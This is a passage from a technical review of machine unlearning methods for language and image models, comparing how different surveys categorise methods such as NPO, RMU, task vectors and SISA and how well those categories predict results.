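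The survey's hypothesis holds for some models. Across four personas, NPO was the best existing method in seven of the eight tests on Llama and Qwen, but in none of the four on Gemma. On Llama, it nearly eliminated sycophancy but did not reduce hallucination, while on Qwen it worked better against hallucination than against sycophancy.

A smaller experiment suggests why methods designed to unlearn content can fail to unlearn a persona. After 30 updates with NPO, Llama reproduced much less of the impolite reference answers, but its forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. The model gave other rude answers instead.

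PACE had the highest score in all twelve tests, though in most of them the model lost a few points on general exams. An attacker could still bring out some of the behaviour by rewriting each prompt up to five times, which lowered PACE's score on Llama from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination.

Li and colleagues left input control out of their main comparison because anyone with the weights can remove an instruction. That is a good reason for open models, but a company that hosts its own model would want to know whether a sentence in the system prompt works as well as the other methods. This is one of the more useful tests still to run, because instructions suppressed brand names so well.

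### What has and hasn't been tested

In the table below, "tested" means that at least one experiment described so far measured the combination. Often only the method's designers ran these experiments, and some results were poor. Untested combinations are marked "argued" if Feng and colleagues rate them as a first or possible choice, and "unknown" if they rate them as secondary at best. Smaller studies may already have tested some of these. The table counts brands as relations.

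| Target | Fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Locate-then-edit | Input control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage or text record | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Memorized picture | Argued | Unknown | Argued | Argued |
| Person, in a language model | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Person, in an image generator | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Person, in a model that takes images and text | Tested | Tested | Tested | Unknown |
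| Single fact | Tested | Tested | Tested | Argued |
| Brand | Tested | Tested | Argued | Tested |
| Artistic style | Tested | Argued | Tested | Tested |
| Object | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Sexual or violent images | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Field of knowledge | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Persona | Tested | Tested | Tested | Argued |

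## What the category label tells a practitioner and what it hides

The survey by Feng and colleagues lists a category and an update scope for each method, so a reader can check how well one predicts the other. The counts below cover the text methods for point-wise targets in the survey's first version.

| Category | All parameters | Some parameters | Added module | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
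| Preference optimization | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locate-then-edit | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Input control | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The category label partly predicts which parameters a method updates. Guessing the most common scope in each category is correct for 22 of the 31 methods, compared with 12 for always guessing "all parameters". The label is a better guide to whether the original weights change at all. They change in all 17 fine-tuning and preference methods, in seven of the eight locate-then-edit methods and in none of the six input-control methods.

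Part of this follows from the definitions, since locate-then-edit means changing selected parts and input control means leaving the weights alone. The category is less informative for fine-tuning, where more than a third of the methods update only some parameters, and for input control, where the methods split evenly. Three preference methods are too few to establish a rule, and DUO, the image method, is an exception because it trains an added module.

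Engineers can also often choose which parameters a method changes. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that many full-parameter methods can be applied to selected weights or to an adapter instead. For this reason, their survey doesn't classify methods by the parameters they change.

### Methods that fit more than one category

SalUn finds the weights to which the forget loss is most sensitive and trains only those. SSU, a text method, also selects weights by their gradients, using a loss that adds random labels to the forget set. Feng and colleagues classify SalUn as fine-tuning and SSU as locate-then-edit, but an engineer needs much the same for both: access to the weights, a forget set and a rule for how many weights to select.

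Other methods are classed as locate-then-edit although they do hardly any locating. UCE always edits the same cross-attention matrices. RMU trains a few layers that engineers choose by trial and error. Qiu and colleagues call this localization by heuristic and distinguish it from methods such as WAGLE, which analyse the forget and retain data. But if a choice made in advance counts as locating, ESD-x should also be classed as locate-then-edit, because it always trains the cross-attention layers.

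Searching for the regions to edit may not improve the result. *SoK* cites controlled experiments in which changing random regions of a language model worked as well as changing the located ones. Guo and colleagues, however, found a clear advantage in editing the layers that look up a fact. The question is still open, so the label "locate-then-edit" alone is not a reason to expect a more precise edit.

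Input control has unclear borders as well. ECO needs a trained classifier, although the main model stays as it was. GRUN goes further and inserts a small trained module between two layers. If $h$ is the hidden vector at that point, the module changes it to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g(h)\,\phi(h)$$

where $\phi$ is a trained correction and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that should stay near 0 for text unrelated to the target. The current version of the survey puts GRUN in the same family as written instructions, while Qiu and colleagues list it among methods that modify a trained model. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can write an instruction but cannot install GRUN.

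### Related calculations under different labels

NPO becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero, yet the survey puts them in different categories. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) writes gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO as interchangeable forget terms in one objective, with the same retain term. Despite the shared limit, NPO and gradient ascent gave different results in the tests on TOFU.

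The case for dividing preference optimization itself is stronger. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) group NPO with gradient difference, because both push the model away from its original answers, and DPO with ordinary training on "I don't know", because both teach a particular reply. Yoon and colleagues make the same distinction between suppressing an answer and training a refusal.

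In image models, ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion use much the same signal, which is the change in predicted noise when the model is given text describing the target. Safe Latent Diffusion uses this signal to steer away from the target during sampling, while ESD trains the model's weights to do so. In tests by Moon and colleagues, the two methods left about the same amount of sexual, violent or disturbing content, but ESD suppressed fictional characters far better. Training on the signal can therefore have a very different effect from applying it during sampling, and it also prevents users from simply switching the correction off.

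ECO and RMU are also related, since both scramble the vectors for texts about the target and leave other texts alone. ECO uses a separate classifier to identify the texts about the target, while RMU trains the model itself to distinguish them.

The built-in version can also raise false alarms. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes work by Dang and colleagues in which unlearning turned words from the forget set into something like backdoor triggers, so the model answered harmless questions less well when they contained those words. Adding random noise during training on the retain set reduced the problem.

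Methods in three categories also share the idea of training a copy of the model further on the target, then subtracting what the copy learned. Eldan and Russinovich's method is fine-tuning because it subtracts this from the logits used to produce the training labels. ULD, a form of inference guidance, subtracts an assistant model's logits while the main model generates text. Task vector methods subtract the change in weights that the extra training produced.

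### Task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task vectors. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the weights after further training on the target, the task vector is $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0$, and the unlearned model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose the further training consists of a single gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss $L$. Then $\tau = -\eta\nabla L(\theta_0)$, and the unlearned model is

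$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

which is one step of gradient ascent. *Model Merging* (2026) states this equivalence for one epoch of gradient descent and shows that it holds approximately for longer training, with an error that grows with $\eta^2$. In experiments reported by *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), the gradients from the first five epochs all pointed in nearly the same direction as the first epoch's, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Those experiments concerned merging models, so they support the mathematics more than any claim about forgetting.

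Gradient ascent and task vector subtraction can diverge over many steps. In a simple example, a model chooses between two tokens and gives the target token a probability of 0.5. Training changes only that token's logit, with a learning rate of 1. After one step, gradient ascent and subtracting the task vector ($\lambda = 1$) both lower the probability to 0.38. After ten steps, gradient ascent lowers it to 0.0002, but subtracting a task vector from ten steps of ordinary training lowers it only to 0.09. Ordinary training slows down as the token's probability rises, so the task vector grows more slowly with each step, while gradient ascent speeds up.

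A task vector can contain more than the unwanted behaviour. A model trained on toxic text also gets practice in grammar, so subtracting the whole vector may weaken the model's grammar as well as its toxicity. Ethos splits the vector into components and subtracts only those it associates with the unwanted behaviour. *SoK* describes another remedy by Kim and colleagues, who train several copies of the model with different settings and subtract only the weight changes that have the same sign in all of them.

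Task vectors require training a copy of the model first, though adapters can reduce the resources this takes. An engineer can then reuse the vector for several requests and, if they keep it, add it back to undo the change.

### Do methods differ more within a category or between categories?

One way to answer this is to calculate how much of the variation in results the categories account for. If $y_{ij}$ is the result of method $j$ in category $i$, $\bar y_i$ the average of the $n_i$ methods in that category and $\bar y$ the overall average, the share is

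$$\frac{\sum_i n_i(\bar y_i - \bar y)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij} - \bar y)^2}$$

A share of 1 would mean that all methods in a category give the same result, and a share of 0 would mean that the categories have the same average.

A rough calculation from Moon and colleagues' figures gives, for six image methods, the percentage of pictures that still contained the target. ESD, anchor-based erasure, Selective Amnesia and Receler are fine-tuning methods, and UCE and MACE are locate-then-edit methods.

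| Target | Share of variation explained by category |
|---|---|
| Celebrities | 19% |
| Artists' styles | 11% |
| Fictional characters | 18% |
| Sexual, violent or disturbing content | 32% |

Dividing the six methods at random into groups of four and two would explain 20% of the variation on average, so the category is hardly better than chance here. For unsafe content, UCE and MACE differ by 26 percentage points although they share a category, while MACE and ESD, which are in different categories, differ by 0.1 points. Over all 24 results, the kind of target accounts for 64% of the variation and the category for less than 1%.

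Six methods are too few to judge the scheme, and the calculation leaves out damage to other concepts. A better test would apply several methods from each category to the same model and targets, with settings chosen so that each method reduces the model's utility by the same amount. Researchers would then compare what remains of the target after paraphrasing, hostile prompts and further training. None of the published comparisons described so far tests all four categories this way.

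For language models, grouping methods by their loss may be more informative than using these four categories. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared twelve methods for removing hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B. Methods that push answers away from the original ones, such as NPO, generally held up better when the model was trained again on some of the forgotten material, while methods that disrupt internal representations, such as RMU, held up better when it was trained on unrelated tasks. Resistance to jailbreaks was more closely related to resistance to retraining on the forgotten material, so a provider could choose a family according to the threat it expects.

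Methods within these families still vary widely. RMU, representation rerouting and TAR are classed in the same family, but in the study by Che and colleagues, accuracy on hazardous questions after tampering ranged from 0.36 to 0.66 across the three. Engineers can add protection against tampering, as in TAR, to methods in several families.

The same type of method can also work on one target and fail on another. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) introduces a version of RMU that worked well for dangerous knowledge on four models with seven to eight billion parameters, but transferred poorly to toxic language. Unlearning toxic language required a different loss, with separate directions for several layers.

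### The survey's new scheme

Feng and colleagues have since replaced their six headings with five families. They now group methods by the output distributions each can reach, so that the comparison works across text, images and sound and doesn't depend on surface details such as update scope. Fine-tuning becomes a family of methods that minimize a combined loss for erasing and retaining. Preference methods and localized edits each keep their own family. Task vectors are now grouped with adapters and other reusable modules, and input control with inference guidance.

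The new definitions make some limits easier to see. If a filter only rewrites the prompt, every output is something the original model would write for some other prompt. A method that reweights outputs multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-\eta s}$, where $s$ measures how clearly the target is present, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If $\eta = 5$ and all other answers have $s = 0$, an answer that contains the target ($s = 1$) and had a probability of 0.9 still has a probability of about 0.06.

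The scheme also classifies mixed methods by whatever mainly determines the outputs they can reach. SPUL trains its soft prompt with a forget loss and a retain loss, but it counts as input control because the base model doesn't change. This rule doesn't settle every case, since SalUn and SSU remain in different families.

A more basic problem is that the first family is defined as the models that minimize the loss, but gradient ascent has no such model because its loss can always fall further. The model an engineer gets depends on when training stops, which the definition leaves out.

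### Other ways to sort the methods

*A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also sorts methods by mechanism, but it counts preference optimization as fine-tuning and has a separate group for methods that use an auxiliary model. *SoK* sorts methods by whether their designers intended to remove the target or suppress it. Qiu and colleagues sort them by whether they apply during training, after training or during inference. The four schemes below group the same methods quite differently.

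| Scheme | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, current version | Combined loss | Preference | Localized edit | Model arithmetic |
| Li, Geng and colleagues | Direct fine-tuning | Direct fine-tuning | Localized modification | Auxiliary model |
| *SoK* | Removal | Removal | Suppression | Removal |
| Qiu and colleagues | After training, text-based loss | After training, text-based loss | After training, activation-based loss | After training, weight arithmetic |

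RMU is the hardest method to classify. Qiu and colleagues list it both as a kind of loss and as a way of choosing layers, while *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) treats it as its own paradigm, separate from localization.

Sorting by intention addresses what a regulator or a person requesting deletion would most want to know, but the label records only what the designers hoped for. *SoK* itself questions whether the methods intended for removal achieve it. It cites an experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues in which a model unlearned with gradient ascent invented an answer to the full question but answered correctly when shown only part of it.

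*SoK* also classifies any method trained through an adapter as suppression, because the original weights stay frozen. That reasoning works while the adapter is separate and someone can switch it off, but it is weaker once an engineer has merged the adapter and released only the merged weights.

Sorting methods by stage gives clear boundaries but puts most of them in the group that modifies a trained model. Qiu and colleagues therefore divide that group by how a method changes the weights and by which weights it changes. RMU can appear twice without contradiction because these are separate questions.

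In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) sort methods by whether they intervene in the data and training signal, the parameters, or the architecture, with further groups for hybrids and exceptions. They classify gradient ascent as data-centric and Eldan and Russinovich's relabelling as parameter-centric. The reverse would seem more natural, since both methods train the weights on text about the target but only relabelling changes the training labels.

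Ożóg and colleagues arrange methods along a continuum from inference-time controls to localized editing to training with a forget loss. They place task vectors next to localized edits, although a task vector can change every weight in the model.

Ratings for whole categories are particularly risky to rely on. Li, Geng and colleagues rate gradient ascent "high" for robust forgetting, but when Che and colleagues tampered with a model trained by gradient difference, its accuracy on hazardous questions nearly returned to its original level. Li, Geng and colleagues also give locate-then-edit methods the top rating for both forgetting and utility, but an engineer relying on that rating would not have expected ROME and MEMIT to destroy models after dozens of edits.

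A more cautious practitioner would look past the label, as Yoon and colleagues advise, and identify what a paper guarantees and which model it uses as a reference.

### Methods that start before training

All four categories start with a finished model, whereas SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training prepares for deletion in advance. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice.

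Suppose there are ten shards with five slices each, and someone asks to delete a record in the fourth slice of one shard. The developer retrains that shard's model from the checkpoint saved after the third slice, using the remaining data. The other nine models were not trained on the record, so they stay as they are.

SISA provides a guarantee that the four categories usually cannot, because the retrained part has not seen the deleted record. It guarantees only untraining, so the combined model may still produce the target from what it learned elsewhere. SISA also requires many stored checkpoints, and it does not help with a model that a developer has already trained in the ordinary way. For language models, researchers have mostly applied it to later fine-tuning, sometimes saving small added modules instead of whole copies of the model.

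### Why the simple labels are still useful

Despite these problems, the four labels give a practitioner a quick idea of what a method requires. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, examples of the target (or at least a name for it), and someone who can run training and judge when to stop. Preference optimization requires the same and may also need alternative answers or matched pictures. Locate-then-edit usually requires someone who understands the model's internal structure, although a formula such as UCE's can replace the training run. Input control mainly requires control over what reaches the model.

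A company that buys access to someone else's model and can't change its weights can rule out the first three categories. Within input control, it still has to check for exceptions such as SPUL, which needs gradients through the model. The removal-or-suppression scheme doesn't help with this choice, because it groups ECO with RMU even though only RMU needs access to the weights. Sorting by stage shows the difference in access about as well as the four labels do, but it groups methods that take a day of training with methods that take seconds to compute.

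The labels would be more useful if they included the loss and the update scope. An engineer who reads "preference optimization, NPO loss, merged adapter" can tell that the loss has a lower limit, that training won't need memory for a full set of weight updates, and that later queries should need no extra compute.
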